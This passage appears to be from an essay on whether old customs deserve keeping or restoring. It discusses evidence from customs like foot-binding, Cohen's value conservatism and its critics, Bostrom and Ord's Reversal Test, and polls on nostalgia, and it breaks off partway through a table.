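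Some beliefs that support such customs are also nearly impossible to test. Mackie describes groups in Nigeria who cut girls' genitals because they believe a baby will die if its head touches the clitoris during birth. No mother would risk her child to find out, so the belief can last indefinitely without being true. Among 70 female students surveyed in Somalia in 1980, 60% wanted genital cutting abolished, but 66% planned to have it done to their daughters. A historian who knew only the second figure might think educated women had examined the custom and approved of it.

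Later research casts doubt on the role of marriage in foot-binding. *Marriage Mobility and Footbinding in Pre-1949 Rural China* (2012) analyses data on 7,314 rural women. Of the women interviewed, 99% had married, though only 66% of those married by 1949 had ever had bound feet. Except in Sichuan, bound feet made no significant difference to a girl's chance of marrying into a wealthier household. However, these women married in the first half of the twentieth century, when the custom was already collapsing in many places. In the kind of trap Mackie describes, a family suffers for leaving a daughter's feet natural only while most other families still bind, so the results count less against his account of earlier centuries.

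In *Bound Feet, Young Hands*, Bossen and Gates (2017) draw on interviews with 1,800 elderly women. They argue that foot-binding kept young girls sitting still at spinning, weaving and other handwork, and that the custom ended when factory goods made this work worth little. Before then, the work could be valuable. One woman from Hubei recalled weaving hemp bags that each sold for enough to buy ten days' rice for a family of eight. Mackie had seen some of Gates's earlier findings and regarded them as compatible with his account, though few of Gates's respondents remembered hearing any campaign against binding.

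If Bossen and Gates are right, foot-binding did work in the sense that it raised the family's income, and it lasted for that reason even though it harmed the girls. Chesterton's rule fits this case fairly well. A reformer who learned why the custom existed, whether to guard rich men's wives or to keep small children at a spinning wheel, would have had a better reason to abolish it than one who thought it merely pointless.

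### Counting the judgement of earlier generations

Selection among groups doesn't require anyone to judge a custom. Burke's bank of reason suggests another argument, that many generations considered the custom and approved of it, and that together they are more likely to be right than we are.

The argument is sound if the generations judged independently. If eleven independent judges each have a 60% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, the chance that exactly k of them are right is C(11, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹¹⁻ᵏ, where C(11, k) is the number of ways to pick k judges from eleven. The sum of these chances for k from 6 to 11 is the chance that the majority is right, which is about 75%, compared with 60% for a single judge.

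If ten of the eleven judges copy the first, who is right 60% of the time, the majority is also right 60% of the time. If three judges think for themselves, each with the same 60% accuracy, and the other eight follow them in roughly equal numbers, the majority is right about 65% of the time. Traditions are probably closer to copying than to independent judgement, because children learn customs before they can assess them. Burke even recommended cherishing prejudices more the longer they had lasted. If each generation takes his advice, its approval adds no evidence to the approval of the one before.

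Independent judges can also share a handicap. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority of eleven is right about 25% of the time, and adding more judges makes the majority even less reliable. Generations of doctors who knew nothing of germs were in that position on some questions. A single judge who is right 80% of the time also does better than the majority of eleven who are each right 60% of the time. We know far more than our ancestors about cyanide, but perhaps not about living with a difficult neighbour, so whether we are that better judge depends on the question.

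### Customs that people gave up

A person who wants to go back usually wants a custom that did not survive. In the example with useful and harmful customs, people drop 1% of useful ones and 5% of harmful ones in each generation, so being dropped has a likelihood ratio of 1/5, or 0.2, as evidence that a custom was useful. For a custom that lasted 250 years before people dropped it, the combined ratio is 1.5 × 0.2, or 0.3, which is evidence against its usefulness. For one that lasted a thousand years, the combined ratio is 5.2 × 0.2, or about 1.04, so being dropped cancels almost all the evidence from its long survival.

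How much a custom's end counts against it depends on why it ended. If a conqueror banned it and would have banned a useful custom just as readily as a harmful one, its end is not evidence either way and the ratio stays at 5.2. If the people who lived with it dropped it as soon as they were free to, the evidence against it is stronger than 0.2. Chesterton's rule about fences applies here in reverse, so anyone who wants to restore a custom should first find out why people gave it up and what has since replaced it.

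Burke recommended a kind of restoration. He told the French that they could have repaired their old constitution, since some of its walls and all its foundations remained. He added that if their recent ancestors seemed unimpressive, they could have looked to earlier ones. But whoever chooses which ancestors to follow has only the small private stock of reason that Burke distrusted.

Chesterton defended restoration more boldly in *What's Wrong With The World* (1910). He argued that you can put the clock back, because human beings made the clock. He thought society could bring back stagecoaches if it chose to, though he granted that this might be very inadvisable. He also argued that an idea's defeat does not disprove it, and that the great ideals of the past failed because people never fully lived by them. That is a fair reason to keep considering old ideas. But if he is right that people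 never fully lived by those ideals, then the ideals have no long record of success, and their admirers have to defend them as they would a new proposal.

### Whether recent changes have been tested less

The economist Robin Hanson would reply that the customs that replaced the old ones have an even poorer record. In *Our Big Oops*, he writes that three hundred years ago the world had hundreds of thousands of largely separate peasant cultures. War, famine and disease put them under constant pressure, and when one took up harmful habits, its neighbours soon replaced it. Since then, most have merged into a few hundred national cultures and then into a single culture shared by the world's elites. Because of peace and wealth, cultures now hardly ever die, while norms change quickly, often because of activists whose aims have little to do with survival. Hanson calls this cultural drift.

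Hanson thinks some parts of culture aren't drifting, because companies can still try different technologies and ways of working, and the bad ones fail. He worries about norms that a person can't easily change alone, such as when to marry and how many children to have. His main example is falling fertility, and he expects that on current trends the world's population and economy will peak and then shrink. Small religious groups such as the Amish, who double in number about every twenty years, could dominate the world within a few centuries. Hanson (2024) adds in *I Fear Maladaptive Culture* that the rapid changes in norms aren't driven mainly by reason. If so, people's recent choice to drop a custom is weaker evidence against it than it looks.

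Foot-binding, which crippled most women in China, counts against the idea that the old selection worked well. The Manchus, who did not bind feet, conquered China in the seventeenth century and tried to abolish the custom in 1665. They threatened severe punishment but failed completely. The custom ended after contact with foreigners had shown people that families elsewhere managed without it. Hanson is right that merging cultures reduces variety, but contact between cultures also lets people compare their customs with others, which people in an isolated village could not do.

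Hayek admitted that a custom can survive without being good. A culture with seven children per family may outgrow one with two and still be worse for nearly everyone in it. Hanson answers that a lineage that dies out can't achieve anything else, so anyone with long-term aims has to care about survival. That is true, but it supports only as much fertility as survival requires, and gives little reason to keep the rest of the old way of life.

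Hanson's argument supports going back less than it first seems to. He says the world has changed very fast for more than a century, with its economy doubling in under twenty years. The customs of 1800 were tested in the world of 1800, so they too are untested in today's world. He doesn't propose simply restoring them. He thinks splitting the world into many small, insular groups might help, but would be hard to enforce and would slow innovation, and that reviving poverty, war and disease would do obvious harm. In a passage that *Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes, he writes that he would like to assume, as most people always have, that his culture will serve him well because it exists, but that he no longer can and feels betrayed.

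Janhonen still thinks people should give that assumption some weight. In *Wisdom of the Established Pattern* (2023), Janhonen defends status quo bias as a form of caution that people evolved because they could never foresee all the consequences of a change. A long-established practice is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, while a new one may have effects that nobody predicted. A custom's purpose may become clear only after people have dropped it, as when hungry farmers ate manioc raw. So Janhonen argues that people who can't say why they oppose a change aren't necessarily mistaken, but accepts that people should guard against the bias in some settings.

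This is a better defence of caution about changing old customs than of status quo bias. Samuelson and Zeckhauser's students favoured whichever investment the great-uncle happened to leave them, even though it had no record of success. A person with the bias doesn't check how long something has lasted or whether anything would have ended it if it had worked badly.

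## Whether valued things deserve keeping or restoring when something better is on offer

A villager might think it wrong to close a three-hundred-year-old market even if she agrees that a supermarket would be somewhat better. She doesn't treat the market's age, or her familiarity with it, as evidence of its merits. She thinks people owe some loyalty to the good things they already have. Philosophers call this value conservatism, the view that there is reason to keep an existing valuable thing even when something somewhat better could replace it. If the view is right, a wish to keep the market could be justified even though the supermarket would be better. It is harder to say whether the view could also justify reopening a market that has closed.

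### Cohen's three grounds

G. A. Cohen, who started the recent debate, was an egalitarian in politics, not a conservative. In *Rescuing conservatism* (2011), he defends a bias in favour of keeping what is valuable. One of his favourite examples is All Souls, his Oxford college, which has no undergraduates. Even if admitting them could make it a different and slightly better college, Cohen has three reasons for leaving it alone.

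Cohen gives most attention to particular value. He thinks people should value All Souls as the particular thing it is, and not as a container for a certain amount of scholarship. Someone who happily destroys a fine statue to make a somewhat better one has valued the first only for the amount of beauty it had. Another reason to keep a thing is its personal value, which comes from its relation to somebody. Cohen was attached to an old pencil eraser that he didn't think especially valuable. Finally, Cohen thinks people must accept some things as given. He finds an attitude of "universal mastery over everything" repugnant and, at the limit, insane. As an example, he imagines a man who slowly replaces the parts of his body with artificial ones.

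The bias has limits. Bader (2013), in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of Cohen's book of that name, writes the condition for replacing x with y as:

y − x > Δ(x)

Here Δ(x) is the extra weight that x gets for existing. If All Souls is worth 100 and its extra weight is 20, the rule allows replacing it with a new college worth 125 but not with one worth 110. Anyone who follows this rule will sometimes give up as much as 20 points of value, and Cohen admitted that conservatism is an expensive taste.

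But caring about particular things doesn't by itself commit anyone to keeping them. In *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, Quigley (2024) recounts the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's example of a painter called Jill. She cares about the particular pictures she is going to paint, not the total amount of beauty in the world, but she has little interest in preserving art. She might even destroy one of her pictures to make another she knows will be worse. So Cohen still has to explain why respect for valuable things should favour those that already exist.

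Some of his cases may make sense without a principle of loyalty. In *Value Conservatism and Its Challenge to Consequentialism*, Sass points out that people who judge actions by the value of their results can count historical significance as part of a thing's value. A new statue may be more beautiful than the old one but less valuable overall, because people have lived with the old one for four centuries. But Sass allows that the reasons to preserve historically significant things may still seem stronger than the reasons to create valuable ones.

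### When a preference for the status quo is rational

If Cohen is right, some of what psychologists call status quo bias may not be a mistake. Nebel argues for this by first asking what could make the bias irrational. Many economists hold that people's reasons come from their desires. If so, no preference is irrational merely because of what is preferred, so a critic has to show that the bias breaks a rule that all preferences must follow.

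One possible standard is that a preference for keeping what we have must survive full information and clear thinking. But experimenters have found status quo bias even when people seem to know every relevant fact about both options. A critic of the preference could add that an ideal chooser mustn't know which option is the status quo. That would remove the bias, but only by assuming that the status quo is irrelevant, which the critic was supposed to prove.

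Preferring existing things to better replacements might be irrational if rational preferences must not draw arbitrary distinctions. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined someone who cares about pain on every day except future Tuesdays, and so prefers hours of agony next Tuesday to five minutes of slight pain on any other day. A critic who can't appeal to the badness of pain might call this preference arbitrary because "Tuesday" is an artificial category. "What exists now" doesn't look artificial in the same way. What it refers to changes with the time of speaking, but what "I" refers to also changes with the speaker, and few people think it irrational to prefer what is better for oneself.

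The critic might also say that the status quo often has an arbitrary origin. Nebel tests this with a case he calls Traffic Genie. A genie offers the British Parliament the chance to switch the country to driving on the right without trouble or expense. The genie will reverse every road sign, and drivers will wake up with vivid memories of having always driven on the right. Many people would say that Parliament has no reason to prefer the left just because it is the status quo.

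Nebel argues that an arbitrary origin doesn't explain why a preference for continuing to drive on the left seems arbitrary. If left-handed lawmakers had chosen the left out of superstition, they would have had a motive, but Parliament would have no better reason to keep the rule now. The preference seems arbitrary because nothing about driving on the left is worth keeping for its own sake. A theory that derives all reasons from desires can't give this explanation, so Nebel concludes that it can't plausibly condemn status quo bias.

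A theory on which the features of things give people reasons can imply that the status quo bias in Traffic Genie is unjustified. But if Cohen's principle is true of those reasons, the same theory will sometimes justify the bias. On this principle, people have reason to preserve a valuable thing, and so to prefer the outcome in which it survives. They have that reason only because the thing already exists. Someone who prefers the status quo because it is the status quo may therefore be responding to a good reason, and Nebel thinks this could help some such preferences pass Bostrom and Ord's Reversal Test.

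Nebel illustrates Cohen's principle with the Book of Job, in which God lets Satan destroy Job's family and later gives him ten more children. Job still has reason to wish that the first children had lived, however good the new ones are. The example is persuasive about children, but Nebel offers it only as an analogy for colleges and customs. He doesn't try to prove the principle, so his conclusion is conditional on it.

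Most arrangements that people want to keep fall somewhere between the irreplaceable, like Job's children, and the merely useful, like the rule of driving on the left. A village market is partly a way to distribute food, which nobody needs to value for its own sake, and partly a gathering with its own character. A villager could ask whether she would miss anything if a supermarket offered the same prices, goods and company. If not, she valued what the market provided rather than the market itself, and Cohen's argument gives her no reason to keep it.

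### From keeping a thing to bringing it back

The wish to go back usually concerns things that are already gone. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, imagines that All Souls College admits undergraduates, hosts kindergarten birthday parties and becomes a Christian rock record label, and that it can reverse these changes right afterwards. Surely Cohen would want to reverse them, but his principle protects whatever valuable thing exists, so it would now protect the new All Souls.

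With the earlier numbers, the old college counts as 120 while it exists, against 110 for the new one. Once the new college has replaced it, the extra weight goes to the new one, which then counts as 130 against 100. Bader points out that the rule also preserves mistakes. Suppose the college should have changed into the version worth 125 but chose the one worth 110. That version now counts as 130, so by this rule the college should not correct its error. Cohen accepted that his principle favours a replacement, once made, over the original, though according to Quigley he regarded this as a shortcoming.

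Cohen's third ground, accepting the given, also gives little support to restoration. McPherson's *Existential Conservatism* describes a conservatism of appreciating and keeping what is good in the world as it is. He contrasts it with the radical who lives for an ideal future and the "golden ageist" who wants to return to an ideal past. Both are disappointed with the given world. A person who accepts the given has to accept that the old All Souls is gone, at least if something good has taken its place.

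Nebel's example is a weaker test than it seems, since a college that has become a record label is probably a worse college. Quigley objects that anyone, conservative or not, would have reason to reverse a change for the worse. The same goes for another of Nebel's cases, in which readers could recover the lost second book of Aristotle's *Poetics* by destroying a forgery written by Averroes. The puzzle is whether anyone has reason to bring back the original when the replacement is just as good or slightly better.

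O'Brien (2021), in *Conservatism Reconsidered*, argues that Cohen's examples don't favour his principle over ordinary theories of value. As a purer case of loyalty to what exists, O'Brien proposes a pair of "mirrored histories". In one, a valuable thing has always existed but perishes at a certain moment. In the other, it comes into existence at that moment and lasts for ever. The thing exists for an equally endless time in both, but only the first history includes its destruction. Someone who prefers the second must be objecting to the loss itself, not to a shortage of valuable things.

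Quigley accepts that the case may isolate a real intuition but doubts that it explains everyday loyalty. Cohen thought that every sane person is conservative to some degree, but someone who was indifferent between the two histories would hardly seem insane. The case also doesn't support restoration. O'Brien's version of the principle can protect things that will exist whatever anyone does, but a lost thing isn't one of them. An objection to destruction may even count against going back, because restoring the old college would mean destroying the new one.

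Nebel proposes that some things are worth caring about for their own sake, and that people have reason to preserve such a thing when and because survival is good for it. People are the clearest case, though he is inclined to include works of art, ecosystems and friendships. There is no such reason to create a replacement, because on a widely held view nothing is better off for having come into existence. Nebel thinks there might be reason to restore a lost thing if existing again would be good for it. But by then the replacement may also be worth caring about, so whether to restore the original depends on the case. Quigley replies that any bias should favour the replacement, because the original has already suffered the harm of destruction and the replacement has not.

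Scheffler, in *Why Worry about Future Generations?* (2018), argues from the attitudes of the people who value a thing. To value something is partly to be attached to it and to see reasons to preserve it. People can't be attached to something they aren't acquainted with, so they can't be attached to a replacement that doesn't exist yet. This account explains restoration better. The day after All Souls changes, its members are still attached to the old college and not yet to the new one, so they have reason to change it back. As they get used to the new college, that reason weakens and they gain a reason to keep what they have.

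The difficulty, Nebel argues, is that if people can be acquainted only with what exists, the members are no longer attached to the old college but to their memory of it. If attachment to a memory can be a reason to recreate something, attachment to a plan should also be a reason to create something new, and the past would have no special claim.

Quigley accepts that consequence. He replaces acquaintance with familiarity, which comes in degrees and can outlast its object. Someone can still know every room of a demolished childhood home, for example. A person can also be familiar with something that has never existed. If a woman has spent years designing her dream house, it seems better to build her that house than a very different, slightly better one. People are usually more attached to the past than to their plans, but only because they know the past in more detail.

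On this account, people have reason to restore something because they are attached to it, and breaking an attachment hurts them. But people could try to stop forming attachments, so this alone doesn't show that they should go on forming them. Quigley answers with Cohen's idea of accepting the given, arguing that someone who is always looking for a better spouse, house or job will probably be less happy than someone content with what they have, even if the search often succeeds. He suggests that a moderate conservative might treat a familiar thing as 1.2 times as valuable as it is, but that treating it as three times as valuable would be indefensible. He concedes that he has said little about how strong the bias should be.

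Suppose that an old college is worth 100 points, its replacement is worth 110, and full attachment to either adds 20. On the day of the change, restoring the old college is the better choice, by 120 to 110. If attachment to the old college halves every five years and attachment to the new one grows to match, the two are equal after about two years. The new college is ahead by 120 to 110 after five years, and by about 129 to 101 after twenty. These rates are invented, and some people never recover from a loss. But if most attachments fade at all, they can justify going back to something slightly worse only for a limited time, which is shorter when the replacement is better.

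The wish to go back plays a different role here than in a poll. The grief of villagers whose market closed last year is itself a reason to reopen it, because reopening would relieve them. Their grief isn't evidence that the market was better than the supermarket, and they needn't claim that it was.

### Longing for a time before one's birth

These views differ over people who long for something they never knew. They seem to have no reason of this kind on Scheffler's view, since they were never acquainted with it. Nebel thinks that is too strict, because many people value features of their heritage that ended before they were born. He holds that everyone has some reason to restore a lost thing if it is worth caring about and would be better off existing again, whether or not they long for it or have even heard of it.

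Quigley notes that a person can learn in detail about things that perished before they were born, but doesn't discuss people who wish they had lived in another era. What follows is an inference from his account. Someone who has spent twenty years studying the music, letters and street plans of 1920s Paris could be truly attached to it, and that attachment would be some reason to bring parts of it back. Most people who tell a pollster that they would rather have been born in 1975 have probably done nothing like this, so their attachment, and any reason it gives them, would be weak.

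Their reason would also resemble that of the woman with the dream house more than that of the bereaved villagers. They haven't lost anything, so they have no broken attachment to mend. And if they built their Paris out of films and novels, as De Brigard describes, the city they are attached to may never have existed. They could still have a reason to create something like it, but that wouldn't be restoration, and the proposal would have to compete with every other plan for something new.

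Quigley's justification for attachment also fits such people badly. He defends forming attachments because it helps people to be content with what they have. An attachment to a vanished era may instead make everything a person has seem second-rate. If so, the person has less reason to cultivate it, unless it is a hobby that brings pleasure and friends.

### Attachment to unjust arrangements

A slaveholder could be as attached to his plantation as Cohen was to All Souls. If attachment to a thing, or its mere existence, gives people reason to keep it, they may seem to have reason to keep slavery, or to bring it back.

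Cohen answers that his principle covers only valuable things. Nebel agrees that injustice has negative value, so the principle gives no reason to preserve it. He applies the same limit to his own proposal. Things can go well or badly for the Nazi Party, he writes, but the party isn't worth caring about for its own sake. Many arrangements mix valuable things with injustice, as ancient Egypt did with its pyramids and slavery. Nebel believes that in most such cases the injustice matters more than keeping the valuable part, though people who rightly end the injustice may still have reason to regret what they lost.

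This reply makes the principle easier to defend but less useful to anyone who wants to know whether the past was good. To apply it to the family life of 1940, people must first decide whether that family life was valuable or unjust, and those who disagree about that will also disagree about whether the principle protects it.

Bader asks why loyalty should apply only to good things. If existing gives a good thing extra weight, we might expect it to make a bad thing count as worse, and Cohen doesn't say why it shouldn't. Suppose a law has a value of −10 and existing takes off another 3. It then counts as −13, so people should replace it with a law worth −12. Once the new law exists, it counts as −15, so they should replace it with one worth −14. Each step looks like an improvement, but the laws get steadily worse. Someone who reasoned this way could even restore a worse law from the past because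 it no longer exists.

Quigley finds it odd to deny that attachment to an unjust law is conservatism, but he calls this conservatism indefensible. He separates three ways of going wrong: people can cling too hard to something good, culpably attach themselves to something bad, or be unlucky. Suppose that suburban housing was once compatible with justice but has become unjust because of its effects on the climate and on the distribution of wealth. People who became attached to the suburbs before that change may have done nothing wrong.

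Quigley also holds that breaking an attachment is a morally significant harm even when justice requires it. For the suburbs, this is a reason to give people time or help to adapt, but not to leave things as they are. It is harder to accept that a slaveholder's grief counts for anything. But if attachments count, so do those of the people he enslaved, including the attachments they formed after abolition to the homes, marriages and work that freedom allowed them. Restoring slavery a generation later would destroy all of that, and by then most of the grief for the old arrangement would have faded or died with the people who felt it.

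## A test for status quo bias, and what it says about going back

A villager who wants to keep the market may be loyal to something valuable or may prefer whatever exists, and may not know which. In 2006 the philosophers Bostrom and Ord proposed a check called the Reversal Test. They meant it for people who oppose a change, but it can be extended to people who want to undo one.

Bostrom and Ord's main example is a safe and affordable treatment that would make people more intelligent. Many people think the long-term results would be bad because cleverer people might get bored more easily, invent deadlier weapons or oppress those who hadn't had the treatment. Bostrom and Ord suggest asking these critics whether it would be good to make people slightly less intelligent instead. Nearly all would say no, which implies they think human intelligence is now at a local optimum, where any small change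 in either direction would make things worse.

Anyone who thinks a change in either direction would be bad has to explain why. If they can't, Bostrom and Ord say, we have reason to suspect status quo bias. They count a preference for what exists as bias only if it is inappropriate, so a good explanation removes the suspicion. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions gives a more everyday example. People who oppose raising a speed limit from 60 to 70 miles an hour, and also oppose lowering it to 50, should be able to say what is so good about 60.

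### Why the present setting is probably not the best

The test is based on the idea that a parameter such as intelligence can take many values, only a few of which are local optima, so it would be a coincidence if the present value were one of them.

Suppose 3 of 100 possible settings are local optima, and 100 societies each have a different setting. Suppose also that all 3 societies at an optimum believe they are at one, and so do half of the other 97. Then about 51 societies believe it, and about 6% of those are right.

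This assumes that nobody chose the settings carefully. If people had adjusted them by trial and error, perhaps 50 of the 100 societies would be at a local optimum. If half of the other 50 still wrongly believed they were at one, 67% of the believers would be right. A shopkeeper who picks bad opening hours loses customers and can try different ones, so the shop's present hours may be close to the best. Nobody has adjusted average human intelligence in this way, although evolution might have done something similar.

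### Four answers to the test

Bostrom and Ord first consider the evolutionary argument for keeping a trait as it is. They accept it for the size of the heart relative to the body, since natural selection would have removed a much worse ratio. They think it fails for intelligence, partly because human surroundings have changed. A taste for sugar, for example, helped people survive when food was scarce but now makes them ill. Similarly, a larger brain once needed more energy than people could easily spare, and a baby with a bigger head might not have survived birth, but food is now plentiful and surgeons can perform caesareans. A useful combination of genes may also never have arisen. And natural selection favours traits that leave more descendants, which can include cruelty, whether or not they make lives go well.

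Transition costs can justify keeping a setting that isn't the best. If everyone became four inches taller, people would have to replace clothes, vehicles and buildings for no obvious gain. Greater intelligence would also cause disruption. Schools would have to rewrite their courses, and some parents would be raising children much cleverer than themselves. Bostrom and Ord reply that the disruption would happen only once, while the benefits would be permanent.

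A person could also refuse a change because it might go badly wrong. Suppose it has a 90% chance of a gain worth 10 and a 10% chance of a loss worth 150. The expected result is 9 − 15 = −6, so it is better to leave things alone. The case for refusing is stronger when the change can't be undone. But uncertainty alone is not a reason to refuse, because the results may also be better than anyone expects. Bostrom and Ord imagine a tribe of early hominids debating whether to become as intelligent as modern humans. The tribe could not have foreseen literature or music. More intelligent people might also be better at dealing with other dangers, such as pandemics.

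The last answer comes from person-affecting ethics, the view that we should benefit people who already exist or who will exist whatever we do. On this view, we have no general reason to create people with very good lives, and perhaps none to turn ourselves into a different sort of person. Yet almost everyone thinks it would be wrong to choose embryos with disorders that cause severe intellectual disability. Bostrom and Ord argue that, whatever the reason, it may also favour choosing embryos that will be more intelligent. Nor does anyone think it would be sensible for people who are already alive to lower their intelligence by eating lead paint. The person-affecting answer works best against an enhancement so large that it would replace a person with somebody else. But children change enormously as they grow up, and we don't think this is bad for them.

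Critics also worry that only the rich could afford the treatment. Bostrom and Ord ask whether the world would then be better if the rich suffered slight brain damage, and whether it would have been better for nobody to learn to read when only elites could. They do find one true local optimum here, because making a person of average welfare either better or worse off will make society less equal.

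Nebel says the effort of deciding is another reason to keep things as they are. He always cycles the same route to a given place, though it may not be the shortest, because working out the best one each time would be more trouble than it's worth.

### The poisoned water supply

People must judge partly by intuition whether the risks and transition costs of a change outweigh its benefits, and status quo bias can affect those intuitions too. Bostrom and Ord therefore devised a second check, the Double Reversal Test.

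In one thought experiment, a chemical that nobody can remove enters the water supply and will cause everyone mild brain damage. Scientists have a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to offset the damage, and it seems obvious that people should take it. Many years later, the chemical begins to disappear. If nobody does anything, people will end up more intelligent than they were before the water was contaminated. The numbers in the table are invented.

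| Stage | Effect of the poison | Effect of the therapy | Average intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the accident | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| The poison arrives | −5 | 0 | 95 |
| People take the therapy | −5 | +5 | 100 |
| The poison disappears | 0 | +5 | 105 |

To stay at 100, people would have to put more poison in the water, which would be absurd. If it is good to let average intelligence rise to 105 in this story, it should also be good to give the therapy to people whose water was never poisoned, since they would end up at 105 too.

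Philosophical Disquisitions explains that "status quo" here can mean either the present average or whatever happens if nobody acts. People act to protect the average when the poison arrives, but prefer to do nothing when it disappears, even though they could protect the average again. So they were never really committed to an average of 100.

Bostrom and Ord argue that this version already allows for the four answers. Anyone who worries about the risks of living in a more intelligent society, for example, should have the same worry when the poison disappears. The test doesn't support every enhancement, though. Suppose people took growth hormone to prevent a fall in average height, and the cause of the fall then went away. They might reasonably stop taking the hormone rather than let everyone grow taller.

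### Where the tests fall short

The two ways of reaching 105 may not be equally burdensome. In *Towards a Heuristic for Nanoethics* (2009), the philosopher Christian Weidemann objected that the Double Reversal Test can confuse the issue, because the practical question is often whether the benefits of an enhancement outweigh the burdens of the transition. Suppose that living at 105 rather than 100 is worth 10 points, that giving everyone the therapy loses 30, and that poisoning the water again loses 20. People who have already had the therapy should leave the water alone, because poisoning it would lose them 30 points in total. People who never had the therapy should refuse it, because they would lose 30 points to gain 10, so someone can give both answers without bias.

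Bostrom and Ord avoid most of this problem by assuming that the therapy is affordable. The gap between the two answers is then small, and a permanent gain in intelligence would probably be worth far more than the cost. But people arguing about an actual reform often disagree about its cost.

Clarke (2016) argues in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* that the Reversal Test needs modifying and that its burden of proof needs a clearer description. He also argues that people can meet this burden in a way Bostrom and Ord overlook, and that the test is useful in fewer cases than they think.

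Bostrom and Ord leave it unclear how heavy the burden of proof is. In one place they ask for "some good reason" to think that the present setting is a local optimum, and in another for "a convincing argument". Most people can give some reason, but a convincing argument may be too much to ask, because they themselves say that nobody can know the long-term results of such a change.

Failing to explain a preference is also weak evidence of bias if unbiased people often fail too. A Tukanoan cook might be unable to say why she leaves the manioc for a few days before making bread, but still be right to do it. If 90% of biased people and 60% of unbiased people can't give a good explanation, the failure has a likelihood ratio of 90/60, or 1.5, and would raise the probability of bias from 50% to 60%.

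Clarke's doubt about the test's range is also reasonable. The test only works for something that can be changed in either direction. A speed limit can go up or down, but it's hard to say what the opposite of legalising divorce would be. Bostrom and Ord add that the test is less decisive for large changes. If the speed limit is 60 miles an hour, limits of 10 and 120 could both be worse even if 65 would be better, so rejecting both is hardly a sign of bias.

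The philosopher and historian of science Alfred Nordmann rejects the whole approach. In *If and Then* (2007), he accuses Bostrom and Ord of offering a false choice between believing human nature is already perfect and endorsing enhancement. He also thinks they put the burden of proof on the wrong people. Those who want action on global warming have to show that the danger is real, whereas Bostrom and Ord expect people to justify their lack of interest in a technology that may never exist.

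The charge of a false choice seems unfair, because a person can cite risk or transition costs without believing that the present is perfect. Nordmann accepts that the charge doesn't apply straightforwardly to the Double Reversal Test. His point about the burden of proof is better, but it applies only to people who decline to judge. If someone claims that greater intelligence would make the world worse, it's fair to ask for their reasons. His complaint about speculation has less force against restoring an old arrangement, because people have already lived under it and left records.

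Nordmann also objects that a human being isn't a collection of parameters to be optimised one at a time. The same may be true of a society. Suppose that children are at school for exactly as long as their parents are at work. Each hour of mismatch takes 5 points off a family's score, and each hour less of school or work adds 1. Shortening the school day by an hour would change the score by 1 − 5 = −4, and lengthening it by an hour would change it by −1 − 5 = −6. A parent who opposes both changes is right. But if school and work both became an hour shorter, the family would gain 2 points. So a setting can be a local optimum when people change it alone, even though they could do better by changing something else with it.

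People who accept Cohen's principle, that valuable things deserve keeping because they exist, have another answer. Nebel points out that both raising and lowering intelligence might damage something valuable that exists now, such as our ways of life. That would be a reason to oppose both changes without claiming that the present is best. He calls this only a partial rescue, because the benefits of greater intelligence could still outweigh the loss.

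Cohen thought the test didn't apply to his view, because Bostrom and Ord discuss only whether a change would have good consequences. Nebel replies that acting rightly can itself make an outcome better. Suppose a man could save two drowning strangers by taking a lifebuoy from his mother, who would then drown. If he leaves her the lifebuoy, more people die, but the outcome may still be better because he did the right thing. Similarly, a world may be better because people in it rightly preserve something.

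Cohen's principle gives people a stronger reason to oppose large changes than small ones. A college that admits one more student is still the same college, so someone who opposes both adding and removing a student can't easily argue that either change would destroy it. The Reversal Test is most decisive for small changes like this, which is often where the principle helps least.

### People who would go back

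Bostrom and Ord don't discuss people who would rather live as others did in 1975. What follows extends their reasoning to such people.

Bostrom and Ord discuss *Beyond Therapy*, in which the US President's Council on Bioethics worried that much longer lives might be worth less. The council then asked whether people had already gone too far and should undo some of the past century's gains in life expectancy. It said it wouldn't favour this, although it didn't regard the present lifespan as ideal. Bostrom and Ord think the council should have explained why both longer and shorter lives would be worse.

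Anyone who thinks modernisation has gone exactly far enough is in the same position. A man who wouldn't give up his smartphone, but hopes nobody will invent anything like it again, has to explain why technology should stop where it is now. He might have a good answer, for example that the next inventions are unusually dangerous.

Someone who wants to go back doesn't face this demand, because they deny that the present is best. Bostrom and Ord say the philosopher Michael Sandel's view may pass the test for this reason. Sandel opposes genetic enhancement because he thinks parents should be open to whatever children they get. He also seems to think that parents already have too much influence over what their children are like, so he would welcome a change that reduced it.

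However, a person can pass the test simply by naming a direction of change. A driver who wants the speed limit lowered from 60 to 50 passes, even if 50 is a terrible idea. Passing removes the suspicion that the person only prefers what exists, but they may be just as biased towards some other time.

### Why that date?

We can reasonably ask someone who would go back to 1975 why they wouldn't choose 1965 or 1985. Some year has to be the best by any given standard, and it could reasonably be 1975, but it would be odd if the best year always came at the same point in the life of whoever was choosing.

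There is some evidence that people's age affects which era they prefer. YouGov asked 2,000 American adults which decades were best and worst for things such as films, fashion and the economy. FlowingData's *When feelings of nostalgia peak* (2024) reports that Andrew Van Dam, who analysed the answers for the Washington Post, found that people's choices depended more on their age than on any particular decade. According to the Washington Post's *When America was ‘great,’ according to data*, differences between generations were far larger than those between parties, races or sexes. Van Dam then measured the gap between each person's birth year and favourite decade, and found a consistent pattern. Human Progress' *America’s best decade according to data* quotes his conclusion that the good old days are when "you were 11", or perhaps 15 for music and sport.

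The pollster Echelon Insights found a similar pattern in popular culture when it asked 1,036 likely voters which period they would return America's music, films and television to (*November 2022 Omnibus Decade Deck*, 2022). Each generation preferred the culture of its own youth, except for Generation Z, which favoured the 1990s. Few people would treat a taste for the songs they heard at 15 as evidence about how good life was at the time.

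People don't judge eras only by how old they were at the time, though. In April 2025, YouGov asked 1,139 American adults to rate the quality of life in 16 periods covering four centuries. Mahoning Matters reports that the Reagan years (1980 to 1991) came top, with 57% calling them excellent or good, followed by the Clinton years (1993 to 2001) with 55%. The Great Depression came last. Hardly any of the respondents could remember the Depression, so they must have been relying on what they had learned about it. The high ratings for the 1980s and 1990s are harder to interpret. Life may have been good then, but some respondents, such as a 48-year-old who was 11 in 1988, may also have been rating their own childhoods.

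To tell the two explanations apart, pollsters would need to offer many dates to people of many ages. The table shows what each explanation predicts on its own, using 1985 as a made-up best year.

| Respondent born in | Year chosen if people pick the time when they were 11 | Year chosen if people recognise the best year |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 1961 | 1985 |
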